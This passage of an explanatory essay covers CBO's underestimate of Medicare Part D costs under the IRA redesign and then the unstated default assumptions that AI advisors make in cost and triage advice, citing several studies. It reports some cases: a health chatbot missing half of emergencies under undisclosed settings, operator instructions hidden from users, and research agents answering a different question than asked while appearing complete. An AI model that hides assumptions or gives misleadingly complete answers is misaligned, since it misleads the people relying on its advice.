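The EIN Presswire version of the announcement, *Congressional Leaders Get Answers from CBO on Unbudgeted IRA Costs* (2026), correctly describes the $700 billion in its background section as an increase in projected Part D outlays, but the quotations above that section still call it a deficit increase.

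CRFB's *Part D Costs on the Rise Due to IRA's Benefit Redesign* offers a way to estimate the law's share of the $700 billion increase. CBO attributes $550 billion of the increase to higher bids from the private plans that provide the coverage, and calls the redesign the leading driver of those bids. CRFB assumes "leading driver" means between 50 and 80 percent, so the redesign would account for $275 billion to $440 billion. Other causes include higher inflation, wider use of weight-loss drugs and plans' expectation of tariffs on medicines. For the original window, CRFB estimates that the redesign will cost $200 billion to $300 billion instead of $30 billion.

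CRFB also thinks the law's drug policies together may still save money. CBO originally counted another $122 billion in savings from stopping a 2020 regulation on drug rebates, which neither CBO's $129 billion nor the chairmen's criticism includes. Whether the policies save money may therefore depend on which provisions are counted.

The chairmen's statements show that politicians can disagree about CBO's figures even when the office doesn't publish a range. In the House Ways and Means Committee's *CBO Confirms Democrats’ Inflation Expansion Act Raised Costs for Seniors & Taxpayers* (2026), Brett Guthrie put the increase at $600 billion, but in the Budget Committee's version of the same quotation the figure is $700 billion. The Ways and Means Committee also wrote that the redesign raised spending to $3,500 per member per month, or $42,000 a year. In its February projections, CBO (2026) lists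 Part D spending per person at about $4,090 in 2035, which is clearly an annual amount. The mistake may come from the chairmen's May letter, which asked for monthly figures.

### Why the estimate was wrong

Under the redesign, a patient in 2026 pays a deductible of up to $615 and then 25 percent of the price of her drugs until she has spent $2,100 in total. She reaches that limit after about $6,550 of drugs and pays nothing for the rest of the year. CRFB says early evidence suggests patients had been more sensitive to price than experts believed, so the old charges had held down spending more than expected. Bettelheim (2026), in *Medicare drug coverage faces an ominous spending outlook*, reports that more than one in five enrollees reached the limit in 2025, when it was $2,000, and that 66 percent of the program's drug spending was above it.

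Some of the figures overstate the change. The average plan bid rose by nearly 180 percent in 2025, according to MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. Most of that increase occurred because the government now pays plans more in advance and reimburses them less afterwards. MedPAC attributes nearly all of the further 33 percent increase in 2026 to higher expected spending.

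The law also made any underestimate more expensive for the government. Premiums used to cover 25.5 percent of costs, so an unexpected $10 billion in drug spending added about $7.5 billion to the federal share. The law limits growth in the base premium to 6 percent a year through 2029, and once premiums reach the limit, the government pays nearly all of the extra $10 billion. If spending is instead $10 billion lower than expected and premiums fall below the limit, the government saves only about $7.5 billion. When the two errors are equally likely, and the forecast puts premiums exactly at the limit, they raise the average federal cost by

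(10 − 7.5) / 2 = $1.25 billion

A score based only on the most likely level of drug spending would therefore be too low, even with an unbiased forecast of that spending. The difference between the mean and the most likely outcome matters most for laws like this one, which require the government to cover unexpectedly high costs.

An interval score might have shown Congress that the $129 billion saving was less secure than it looked, because it was the net of larger savings and costs. But the range would have been based on the same assumptions as the point estimate, and analysts who are wrong about how patients respond to prices are likely to be wrong about how uncertain they should be, too. CRFB notes that earlier redesign proposals had scores between a saving of $50 billion and a cost of $30 billion over ten years. A range based on those scores would have missed the $200 billion to $300 billion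 that CRFB now expects.

The same history is good evidence against partisan bias. MedPAC had recommended a redesign, President Trump had called for one, and both parties had written bills to create one. CBO and other estimators scored all of these plans as close to budget neutral. If they underestimated how patients would respond, the error would have helped a Republican redesign as well. CBO also wasn't the only forecaster to miss the increase. Drug Channels (2026), an industry site, reports that the agency that runs Medicare raised its projection of 2033 Medicare drug spending from $259.5 billion to $314.9 billion in one year.

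Even some harsh critics of the law blame it more than they blame CBO. American Action Forum's *How ‘Bout Them Price Controls?* quotes the opening of the July letter and attributes the overrun to "bad incentives" in the legislation. The chairmen accused Democrats of misleading the public and criticized CBO for being inaccurate.

The first of the three tests helps separate what CBO can fix from what it can't. Claims data will show how much more medicine people take once it is free, and CBO is updating its models. CBO (2026) has told Congress that experience with the first negotiated prices in Part D will also inform its estimates for drugs that doctors administer. No data will show whether the extra use is a good thing. CRFB calls some of it "overutilization", while Bettelheim notes that the limit was good news for patients with cancer or multiple sclerosis who had faced very high bills. The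 score counts the federal spending the same way whether a patient can finally afford a cancer drug or has stopped looking for a cheaper generic.

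## What do AI advisors assume when a question leaves the assumptions open?

Congress has rules for measuring what a bill costs, but people who ask an AI system whether something is "affordable" or "worth it" rarely supply any. The language model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude then has to assume what to compare the purchase or policy with, how many years to count, whose costs matter, and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

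A homeowner might ask whether it is worth insulating her walls. The work costs $9,000, a government grant pays $3,000 of that, and her heating bills will fall by $500 a year.

| What the answer assumes | Result |
|---|---|
| Ten years, her own money | loses $1,000 |
| Twenty years, her own money | gains $4,000 |
| Twenty years, her own money, with a 5 percent discount rate | gains about $200 |
| Twenty years, with the grant as a cost too | gains $1,000 |
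| Ten years, compared with a $2,000 wall repair that she would otherwise need | gains $1,000 |

The model can't avoid these choices by declining to recommend anything. If it replies only that the work will cost her $1,000 more than it saves, it has already chosen to count ten years of savings, consider only her own budget, and compare the work with leaving the walls alone. If the savings are uncertain, its answer also carries inductive risk, because an error could lead her to make a bad investment or pass up a good one.

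### Where the defaults come from

A default assumption is one an advisor makes when the person asking hasn't specified what to assume. It can arise without anyone choosing it, because developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and the model can pick up conventions from that text. For example, news reports usually gave the cost of the 2025 tax law over ten years, so a model trained on them will probably give ten-year totals too.

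Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers. Raters can easily see that an answer is rude or confusing, but they are less likely to notice that it leaves out a cost to state governments, so their ratings probably do little to correct that kind of default.

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses its document directly in training, including to rank responses. Anthropic says Claude also uses the document to produce training data. A sentence in the document can therefore influence many later answers without a human rater considering the point.

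The last source is the company that builds a product on top of the model. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* lets such companies change Claude's default behavior within Anthropic's policies, and it warns Claude that users may not be able to see a company's instructions. A bank might instruct the model to compare mortgages by their cost over five years, and a customer who planned to stay in the home for thirty might never find out. OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but a five-year default that nobody thought about would not break that promise.

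### Hidden priorities in medical triage

The best evidence about defaults comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a model's advice with what doctors would have done. In early 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on written cases, it caught only 48 percent of the emergencies. It advised some patients with life-threatening conditions, such as impending respiratory failure, to see a doctor within a day or two.

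One might conclude that the service did not know enough medicine. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, argue that much of the problem lay elsewhere, in how the service weighed a missed emergency against an unnecessary trip to the hospital. If a missed emergency is *k* times as bad as an unnecessary trip, an advisor should send the patient whenever

probability of an emergency > 1 / (*k* + 1)

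If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary trip (*k* = 10), the threshold is one in eleven, or about 9 percent. If it is only a tenth as bad, the threshold is about 91 percent. The same reasoning determined the best point estimate for CBO when underestimates were *k* times as bad as overestimates.

The formula can also be used to infer *k* from a model's advice. If a model puts the chance of an emergency at 20 percent and recommends staying home, its advice implies that a missed emergency is at most four times as bad as a wasted trip. The researchers asked six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, each at three levels of reasoning, for a probability in one conversation and a recommendation in another. They then calculated the value of *k* that best explained each model's recommendations.

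In the main comparison, the models gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability of being urgent than a randomly chosen non-emergency 95 to 99 percent of the time. Without instructions about priorities, the models from the other families caught 94 to 100 percent of emergencies and sent 12 to 28 percent of non-emergency patients to the hospital unnecessarily. ChatGPT Health sent about 10 percent unnecessarily, but it missed half of the emergencies.

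The researchers then told GPT-5-mini, the model the service reportedly used, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral. The share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50 percent, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. The instruction contained no medical information, so it must have changed how the model used what it already knew.

But priorities explain only part of the failure. ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than decisions based on GPT-5-mini's probabilities could have caught at the same low rate of false alarms. The researchers suggest that the service may not have applied any single set of priorities consistently. They could not check this because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions.

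The main comparison also rests on few cases. Its 64 emergencies seem to come from only four underlying cases, because each case appeared in 16 versions in the original study, varying such things as the patient's race and sex. A larger set of 640 emergencies gave a similar but weaker result, an improvement of about 30 percent. In most of the additional cases, doctors agreed that the patient needed urgent attention but were unsure whether she needed the emergency department. Counting those as emergencies is itself a choice about which error to risk, like the choice in Douglas's example of the borderline slides.

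The defaults varied a lot between models, and a model's default could change with the amount of reasoning it did. All the models gave moderate to strong priority to safety, but ChatGPT Health leaned the other way, perhaps because of its undisclosed settings. The two findings are hard to compare because most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated. A hospital that adopted one of these models would be accepting somebody's view of how many false alarms a missed emergency is worth, without knowing what it was.

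Stating the priority usually helped. GPT and DeepSeek models followed the requested ratio closely with reasoning on. Anthropic's models moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially when the researchers asked for extreme ratios. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to the requested ratio without reasoning.

### Noticing that something is missing

People often don't state a priority, and a model that detects the omission can at least ask about it. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small models detect such omissions. In one case, a 27-year-old student has passed none of nine courses, and the model must decide whether to offer academic support. The complete version gives a cost of 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to prevent a dropout. The incomplete version replaces the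 first cost with an irrelevant sentence about the intervention taking 45 minutes. A response counted as correct only if it gave a probability, named the missing cost and made no decision.

The researchers gave such cases to three sizes each of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, models that anyone can download. When asked for a direct answer, the models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11 to 43 percent of cases. Half of the cases were complete, so a model that called every case complete would have scored 50 percent. The models scored lower, so besides overlooking gaps, they must have reported some that were not there. Step-by-step reasoning or a worked example helped the larger models, but no score exceeded 87 percent. After further training on similar cases, five of the six models scored at least 93 percent and the smallest Gemma scored 85 percent.

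These results show that small models can learn to notice a missing cost, but the test was easier than ordinary use because the researchers asked the models whether a cost was missing. A homeowner who asks about insulation gives no such hint. The researchers did not test the largest commercial models, which may do better.

The test's standard is also too strict for some cases. If the student is 95 percent likely to drop out, support is the right choice unless giving unnecessary support is more than 19 times as bad as allowing a preventable dropout. A sensible advisor could say this and recommend support without knowing exactly how the two mistakes compare. A missing assumption matters much more when plausible values of it lead to different advice.

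Even when every cost was stated, between a quarter and a half of the untrained models' direct decisions contradicted the probability the model had just given. The models also changed their probabilities when the researchers added costs to a case, although the evidence stayed the same. Douglas's rule for experts forbids this, because how bad a dropout would be is not evidence of how likely it is.

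### When models ask, and what they gain

Larger models do ask questions, but how often depends heavily on the model and the task. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that carry out many steps with software tools. They deleted details that the agents might need, producing 285 incomplete tasks, and let each agent question a simulated user, another language model that knew the missing details. The table shows results for three of the five models on two of the three kinds of task. An agent succeeded at a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeded.

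| Model | Tool-use tasks: attempts with a question | Success without and with questions | Code repair: attempts with a question | Success without and with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42%, 74% | 81% | 69%, 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |

Asking helped most where the agents did it often, but many of the questions were unnecessary. The researchers used another model to judge the questions. By that model's ratings, GPT-5.2 asked for too much in 38 percent of the attempts in which it asked anything, and Gemini 3 Flash was more likely to ask for too little. All of these models now have successors, so the ranking may be out of date.

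The number of questions the agents asked also depended on how their instructions described the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when the instructions described a supervisor waiting to answer, and 124 when they described a busy executive. Its work improved less with the executive description. A description of the user that is unrelated to the task can therefore determine whether the model asks about an assumption or makes one.

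Vague wording sometimes caused more trouble than deleting information outright. When the researchers replaced a file's name with "the file", agents often guessed confidently and got it wrong, whereas missing information seemed easier to notice. "Affordable" and "worth it" are similarly vague because they imply a standard without specifying it.

A question is worth asking if the answer could change the advice. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define its value as the expected result of the best advice after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of the best advice without it. If the homeowner is equally likely to stay for ten or twenty years, and nobody asks, the best advice is to insulate:

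average gain without asking = (−1,000 + 4,000) / 2 = $1,500

If the advisor asks, she can skip the work when she is leaving after ten years:

average gain after asking = (0 + 4,000) / 2 = $2,000

Asking the question is worth $500 to her, minus the effort of answering it. Asking about the color of the walls is worth nothing, because no answer would change the advice.

The researchers applied this idea to image generation. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from a small model, and rewarded it for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. With one question per detail, the model recovered 27.7 percent of the hidden details before training and 78.2 percent after. When it could not ask questions, it recovered about 14 percent both before and after, so the training had improved its questions rather than its guessing.

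In a further experiment with 76 people, the trained model helped them match a picture more closely with fewer questions and in less time. But when the model chose when to stop asking questions in the simulated tests, it tended to stop too early and recovered fewer details.

In both studies, the simulated user had a complete description of the task and could look up the answer. Pu and colleagues excluded requests with more than one reasonable interpretation. A homeowner probably knows how long she plans to stay, but someone who asks whether the country can afford a tax cut may have no budget window in mind. If the advisor asks him for one, he has to make a value choice, possibly for the first time.

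An agent that assumes the wrong file also tends to fail visibly, but an answer based on the wrong number of years looks as complete as one based on the right number.

### Do the defaults favor one political side?

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers about 20 contested issues, including abortion, immigration and taxes on the wealthy. The researchers adapted 200 questions from Reddit posts and generated eight answers to each. Five were the default answers of different models. GPT wrote the other three, one for each side and a balanced one that gave each side a short paragraph and closed with a sentence about tradeoffs and reasonable disagreement.

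Participants gave their own position on an issue, then rated one answer without knowing which model wrote it. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | People on the more conservative side | People on the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
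| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Four of the five defaults pleased liberals more than conservatives. Grok looks neutral on average, but it leaned liberal on some issues, such as abortion, and conservative on others, such as taxing the wealthy. Its average approval among liberals was also low compared with the other models. Several models' answers on school vouchers pleased conservatives more than liberals, so a single score for a model's politics can hide differences between issues.

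Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as one that gets as much approval as possible from both sides while keeping their approval as equal as possible. The balanced answer came closest to this on 60 percent of the issues. Each side approved of balanced answers only slightly less than answers that argued its own side. Conservatives gave them 0.68 rather than 0.74, and liberals gave them 0.69 rather than 0.75. The gap was much larger on a few issues, especially for conservatives on abortion. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

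This is good evidence that most of these models had a political lean in 2026, and that asking for balance can nearly remove it. It is weaker evidence about assumptions, because both sides may approve of an answer that uses a ten-year window and leaves out later taxpayers, who do not take part in surveys. Some participants did object to a default of this kind, the use of cost-benefit analysis on moral problems, which they found dehumanizing.

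### Time horizons, discount rates and baselines

None of these experiments measured how many years a model counts when the question doesn't specify, what discount rate its advice implies, or which baseline it uses for a tax cut. Researchers could adapt the triage method to measure these. For example, they could ask a model whether to buy insulation that costs $6,000 and saves $500 a year, and vary only how long the savings last. The insulation pays for itself in twelve years without discounting, and in almost nineteen at a 5 percent discount rate. The number of years at which the model's advice changes from no to yes would show the discount rate implied by its advice, even if it never mentioned one.

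A similar test could reveal the baseline a model assumes. Researchers could ask the model to estimate the cost of extending a temporary tax cut, describing the extension either as a new tax cut or as preventing a tax increase, and see whether the estimate changed.

### What developers and the government ask for

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behavior. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the headings of the February 2025 version, which include "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" and "Assume an objective point of view". OpenAI wrote in its summary that a model should "clarify assumptions and uncertain details". It also tested how well its models followed the document, and reported a significant improvement on the year before with plenty of room for further improvement.

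Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to "make too many of its own assumptions" about what a user really wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It also tells Claude to meet standards that a user would expect but might not mention, which for a congressional staff member could include a ten-year window. But these instructions mainly concern what the user wants, and they depend on the model noticing an ambiguity. A model that has already assumed a ten-year window may not notice that a question about whether insulation is worth it is ambiguous.

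Anthropic's separate work on politics is about opinions. The company aims for what it calls political even-handedness, which means treating competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement (Fortune, 2025). In its own test, Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4.5 more even-handed than GPT-5 and Llama 4, and about level with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The approval study, which used different model versions, found a lean in Claude too, though a smaller one than in GPT or Llama.

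According to Stray and colleagues, the White House ordered in July 2025 that all government contractors supply "ideologically neutral" AI. That phrase does not by itself specify whether a model should count budget effects over ten years or thirty, or whether an expiring tax cut belongs in the baseline.

An AI system could answer a question about the 2025 tax law by giving supporters and opponents a paragraph each and expressing no opinion. Both paragraphs could assume that the law adds $3.4 trillion to deficits. Another system could write an equally balanced answer that assumes the law saves $366 billion. Both answers could pass a test for equal treatment of viewpoints without telling the reader that the Senate and CBO used different baselines.

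## How should an AI advisor choose and disclose its default assumptions?

An AI advisor can't avoid making assumptions, so it needs good reasons for the ones it chooses and should tell the user which ones affect the answer. For example, a hypothetical family is thinking of buying a heat pump, which warms a house by drawing heat from the air or ground outside. The pump costs $12,000 and would save $700 a year compared with the family's furnace.

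| | Over ten years | Over fifteen years |
|---|---|---|
| The furnace still works | loses $5,000 | loses $1,500 |
| The furnace needs a $6,000 replacement anyway | gains $1,000 | gains $4,500 |
| It needs replacing, but cheaper heat leads the family to use more, so the saving falls to $560 a year | loses $400 | gains $2,400 |

The furnace's condition determines the baseline, the number of years is the window, and the family's use of heat is a behavioral assumption.

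### Six rules from the budget cases

The budget disputes suggest six rules for an advisor. Researchers have tested some of them on AI systems, though mostly on tasks other than this kind of advice. The rest are inferences from the analogy.

| Rule | Budget case behind it | Status for AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Name the comparison | Two scores for the 2025 tax law | Partly tested, on research reports that stated their assumptions |
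| Keep one convention across rival options | CBO's fixed baseline during a round of legislation | Inference |
| Show a second result when a reasonable change reverses the answer | Federal loans at two discount rates | Inference, with a few doctors' comments on a similar format |
| Ask when the answer depends on the user's values | CBO's view that value judgments belong to Congress | Tested for missing facts and details; an inference for values |
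| Give ranges for uncertain facts | The proposal for low and high scores | Inference |
| Let the user set the assumptions | The Budget Committees' power over estimates | Tested in medical triage, with uneven success |

### Naming the comparison

The comparison matters most in this example. Changing it moves every result by $6,000, while five more years of savings add only $3,500. An advisor can state the comparison in a few words, such as "compared with keeping your furnace".

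Language models have done badly on questions of this kind. Shu and Zhao (2025), in *Can AI Make Energy Retrofit Decisions?*, gave seven models descriptions of 400 American homes and a menu of upgrades, mostly heat pumps with or without insulation and electric appliances. On average, the models found the upgrade that would cut carbon dioxide most for 38.8 percent of the homes, but the one with the shortest payback, the time an upgrade takes to earn back its cost, for only 11.1 percent. Random guessing among the study's ten groups of upgrades would have done about as well on payback. When asked for the shortest payback, most models chose the upgrade with the lowest upfront cost and ignored the savings. All seven models date from February 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

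The study's answer key had its own default assumption, that the family could keep its existing heating. Shu and Zhao calculated payback by dividing the full cost of each upgrade by its yearly savings, which gives 17 years for the heat pump in the example. If the furnace needs replacing, only the extra $6,000 counts, and the heat pump pays for itself in less than nine years. A model that allowed for the furnace needing replacement could therefore have lost marks.

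If the furnace is old but still running, the family could also wait and buy the heat pump when the furnace fails. An advisor that compares the heat pump only with a new furnace leaves that option out.

An AI advisor can state its assumption and still have chosen the wrong one. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three deep research agents, AI systems that search for sources and write long reports with citations. The researchers removed details from test questions and graded each report against the complete question. Most often the agents did not notice the missing details. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, the reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than those whose agents had noticed nothing.

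That result may be weaker evidence against disclosure than it appears. The researchers suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is serious, and a serious gap would hurt any answer. The grades also measured only how well a report answered the original question, so a report earned no credit for telling readers that it had answered a different one.

Two other findings from the study help an advisor decide what to disclose. Removing the scope of a question, such as its time period or place, usually did more damage than removing preferences about criteria or format. Citations supported the reports' claims about as well after these removals as before, so a user who checked the sources would not discover that the agent had answered the wrong question.

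### Treating rival options alike

The family now gets a quote for a second heat pump, which costs $9,000 and saves $450 a year.

| | $12,000 model | $9,000 model |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years, furnace works | −$5,000 | −$4,500 |
| Ten years, furnace needs replacing | +$1,000 | +$1,500 |
| Fifteen years, furnace works | −$1,500 | −$2,250 |
| Fifteen years, furnace needs replacing | +$4,500 | +$3,750 |

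Over ten years the cheaper model comes out $500 ahead whatever the furnace's condition. If an advisor assumed a working furnace for one model and a failing one for the other, it could report a $5,000 loss for the first and a $1,500 gain for the second. The different furnace assumptions would account for $6,000 of that $6,500 gap. This could easily happen if the family asked about the two models in separate conversations, or if the advisor copied each seller's own figures. Asking several AI systems could make the problem worse, since Shu and Zhao found that their seven AI models chose the same upgrade less often than chance would predict.

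An advisor that applies its assumptions consistently must still choose how many years to count. The more expensive model costs $3,000 extra and saves $250 more each year, so its savings exceed its extra cost only after twelve years. An advisor that counts ten years for every product treats all sellers alike but still favors cheap equipment over equipment that saves more.

### Second results and ranges

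If the furnace still works, the heat pump loses money over both ten and fifteen years, and it loses more if the family uses more heat. The advisor can give a single figure in that case because no reasonable change in the assumptions reverses the advice. If the furnace needs replacing, heavier use turns a ten-year gain of $1,000 into a loss of $400, so the advisor should mention that possibility.

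Checking for reversals also keeps an answer short. Six assumptions with two plausible settings each would produce 64 results, and a family that had to read them all would probably miss the one that applied to it. The advisor can test every combination and report only the assumptions that change its advice. Often it can also give the point at which the advice changes. For example, the heat pump recovers its extra cost over a new furnace within ten years if it saves at least $600 a year. A family that expects to save $700 a year can then see that the advice would change if its savings fell more than $100 short.

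People may find a second result unwelcome. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, a 2026 study of physicians, reports written comments from 158 participants who had received AI advice on patient cases. Five participants in a group shown several treatment options expressed confusion or discomfort when those options diverged. One wrote that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Five comments are weak evidence, but they suggest that an advisor should attach a condition to each result. For example, "Buy it if your furnace is failing, otherwise wait" contains two opposing recommendations, but the family can tell which one applies.

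Ranges work best for uncertain facts. If the furnace needs replacing and the family will save between $560 and $700 a year, the ten-year result lies between a loss of $400 and a gain of $1,000. If the advisor's range also covered the furnace's condition and the number of years, it would run from a loss of $6,400 to a gain of $4,500. That range is accurate but nearly useless, because it treats the furnace's condition as uncertain when the family could have the furnace inspected.

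Even the $400 loss reflects a value judgment. It correctly describes the family's finances but leaves out their comfort. The family chooses to spend an extra $140 a year on a warmer house, so the warmth is presumably worth at least that much to them. If the advisor counts it, the heat pump still gains them at least $1,000 over ten years. The advisor can forecast how much heat the family will use, but whether to count their comfort depends on what they meant by "worth it".

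### What to ask

The furnace's condition can reverse the advice, and the advisor can't look it up. Asking the family is much easier than guessing with enough confidence. If the advisor counts ten years, wrongly recommending the heat pump costs the family $5,000, while wrongly advising against it costs them $1,000, so the advisor would have to be more than about 83 percent sure that the furnace needs replacing before recommending the heat pump.

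People often leave out such details. Wen and colleagues examined 203 questions that three junior researchers had asked an AI system and later rewritten. The final version added information in 176 cases, and in 45 percent of those the first version had left out part of the question's scope.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that models can often detect that a question is ambiguous but rarely ask for clarification. Giving them retrieved documents makes them less likely to ask, whether or not the question is ambiguous. An advisor that first looks up heat pump prices and reviews may therefore be less likely to ask about the furnace's condition, which no review could describe.

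A model that asks clarifying questions can still miss a choice the user left open. *Asking but Missing* (2026) studies models that turn plain-language questions about data into computer programs, asking clarifying questions before they write the program. If a model fails to ask about an open choice, it fills the gap with a default and can return a wrong result. Similarly, an advisor might ask about the furnace and the size of the house, then count ten years without saying so. After answering several questions, the family could reasonably think they had covered everything, so the advisor should still state any important assumption it did not ask about.

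Questions about values are harder, because the user may not have an answer ready. A family may not know how much it cares about carbon emissions in general, but it can more easily say whether lower emissions are worth $1,500 over fifteen years, which is what the heat pump would cost if the furnace kept working.

### A poor answer and a good one

A poor answer could be as short as this:

> No. The heat pump costs $12,000 and would save you only $7,000 over ten years, so you would lose $5,000.

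The arithmetic is correct, but if the furnace is about to fail, following this advice would cost the family $1,000 over ten years, or $4,500 over fifteen, and nothing in the answer would prompt them to check whether it is.

Dropping the "no" and leaving the decision to the family would not help, because the $5,000 loss already amounts to a recommendation.

A better answer needs about a hundred words more:

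> It depends mostly on your furnace. If it works well, I'd keep it, because the heat pump would leave you $5,000 worse off after ten years and $1,500 worse off after fifteen. If you need a new furnace anyway, at about $6,000, I'd buy the heat pump. You'd be about $1,000 ahead after ten years and $4,500 after fifteen. If you use more heat than you do now, you could lose the ten-year gain, though your house would be warmer. I've counted only your own money, so my answer could change if you'd pay to lower emissions. Does your furnace need replacing, and how long do you plan to stay?

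This answer still leaves out the discount rate. Discounted at 5 percent a year, the ten-year gain over a new furnace becomes a loss of about $600, and the fifteen-year gain shrinks to about $1,300. A family that would have to borrow the money should know this, so the advisor might also ask how they plan to pay.

Designers of specialized tools face the same choice. *Catalyzing Informed Residential Energy Retrofit Decisions via Domain-Specific LLM* (2026) describes a model that takes simple details about a house, such as its age, size and location, and returns a short list of upgrades, each with its cost, energy savings, carbon reduction and discounted payback. Reporting carbon and money separately lets the homeowner decide how much each matters. But the discounted payback depends on a discount rate that most homeowners would not know to ask about.

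### When the user sets the assumptions

A family spending its own money should be able to decide how far ahead to look. The triage experiments suggest that capable models can often follow a stated priority, but when Shu and Zhao told models to consider "both initial investment and energy cost savings", the models considered both in their reasoning and still often recommended the same upgrade as before. An advisor that accepts a user's assumptions should therefore check that its final recommendation follows from them.

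Users can also choose assumptions to get the answer they want. A family that wants the heat pump can count fifteen years of savings, assume the furnace is at the end of its life, and get a gain of $4,500. A relative who thinks the heat pump is a waste of money can count ten years, assume the furnace can be kept, and get a loss of $5,000. The Senate did something similar with its 2025 baseline.

If the family fools itself, it suffers most of the consequences, whereas the Senate was deciding how much future taxpayers would owe. Users should therefore have the most freedom to choose assumptions when they are deciding for themselves. If someone wants figures to persuade a co-owner or a group of voters, the advisor should show the requested result alongside the result under the usual assumptions. CBO did this in the footnotes of its June 2025 letter.

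It would also help if, before showing any results, the advisor asked how long the family plans to stay, so that they can't choose a number of years to get the result they want. Questions about values have to come after the results, since people need to see the $1,500 before they can say whether lower emissions are worth it. This order seems a reasonable compromise, but I inferred it from the budget cases, and none of the studies here tested it.

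Some evidence suggests that people want more than agreement from an advisor. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants read advice on dilemmas and preferred an advisor that reasoned from the participants' values but recommended a different decision from the one those values favored. The researchers recorded which advisors people selected but did not measure whether anyone reconsidered a decision.

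An advisor may also infer assumptions from what it knows about the user, though *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) gives a reason for caution. The study kept the AI's recommendation and evidence the same and varied whether it tailored its arguments to a person's circumstances. Tailoring raised reconsideration from 35.0 to 59.2 percent, but people's ratings of the AI's quality and trustworthiness did not detectably change. Ratings may therefore not show when personalization has made an answer more influential. If an advisor counts fifteen years because the family has small children, it should tell the family so.

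A fixed public convention would limit this kind of tailoring and make answers predictable, but sellers could exploit that predictability. If every advisor counted ten years, an installer could take $1,000 off the price of the heat pump and require a $3,000 overhaul in year eleven. The heat pump's ten-year gain over a new furnace would double to $2,000, but the family would end up paying $2,000 more than under the original offer. The convention would also favor some sellers over others, since counting ten years helps those selling furnaces and counting fifteen helps those selling heat pumps. An advisor can still start from such a convention if it also looks for large costs just past the cutoff.

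### Eight approximations of neutrality

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI system can't be fully neutral on political questions because people disagree about where the neutral point lies, a moderate position is still a position, and staying silent favors the stronger side. But they agree with the philosopher Joseph Raz that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. Their ideas were meant for political bias, and the last column below extends them to assumptions.

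| Approximation | What it means | Does it help with assumptions? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The AI declines to answer | No; the family is left with whatever default it already had |
| Avoidance | The AI gives related information without answering directly | No; the information can imply a comparison |
| Reasonable pluralism | The AI presents all reasonable viewpoints | Yes, for assumptions that change the advice |
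| Output transparency | The AI labels a biased answer as biased | Yes; it can name the comparison and the years |
| Uniform neutrality | The AI responds consistently across users and similar topics | Yes, unless the users' relevant facts differ |
| Reflective neutrality | The AI mirrors the user's own bias | Only for private choices |
| System transparency | The developer discloses the system's general biases | Yes; it can publish a list of defaults |
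| Neutrality through diversity | Many AI systems with different biases coexist | Only if their assumptions differ and users can see how |

Fisher and colleagues give an example of avoidance that shows why it fails here. Someone asks what share of a budget should go to schools, and the AI replies that the current share is 30 percent. The researchers warn that this reply may look like an endorsement of 30 percent. The reply also sets a baseline, because the reader will now see any other figure as an increase or a cut.

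Reasonable pluralism can give the reader too many views to weigh, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable. Facts narrow the choice of assumptions for a heat pump, since nobody should count forty years of savings from a machine that will last fifteen. But facts help much less with a tax cut, because both sides in 2025 had serious arguments for their baselines.

The researchers compare the eight techniques on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control. Uniform neutrality does best, failing only on control. They define it as

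M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

Here M(x | K) is the system's answer to question x when it has information K about the user, and L is different information. The definition needs a limit when applied to assumptions, because a family's baseline should depend on the condition of its furnace but not on its politics.

Reflective neutrality would give the Senate majority a baseline under which its tax cuts cost nothing, and give the minority one under which they cost trillions. Consulting a dozen AI systems with different political leanings would not necessarily reveal how much the estimate depends on its assumptions, because they could all use the same ten-year budget window.

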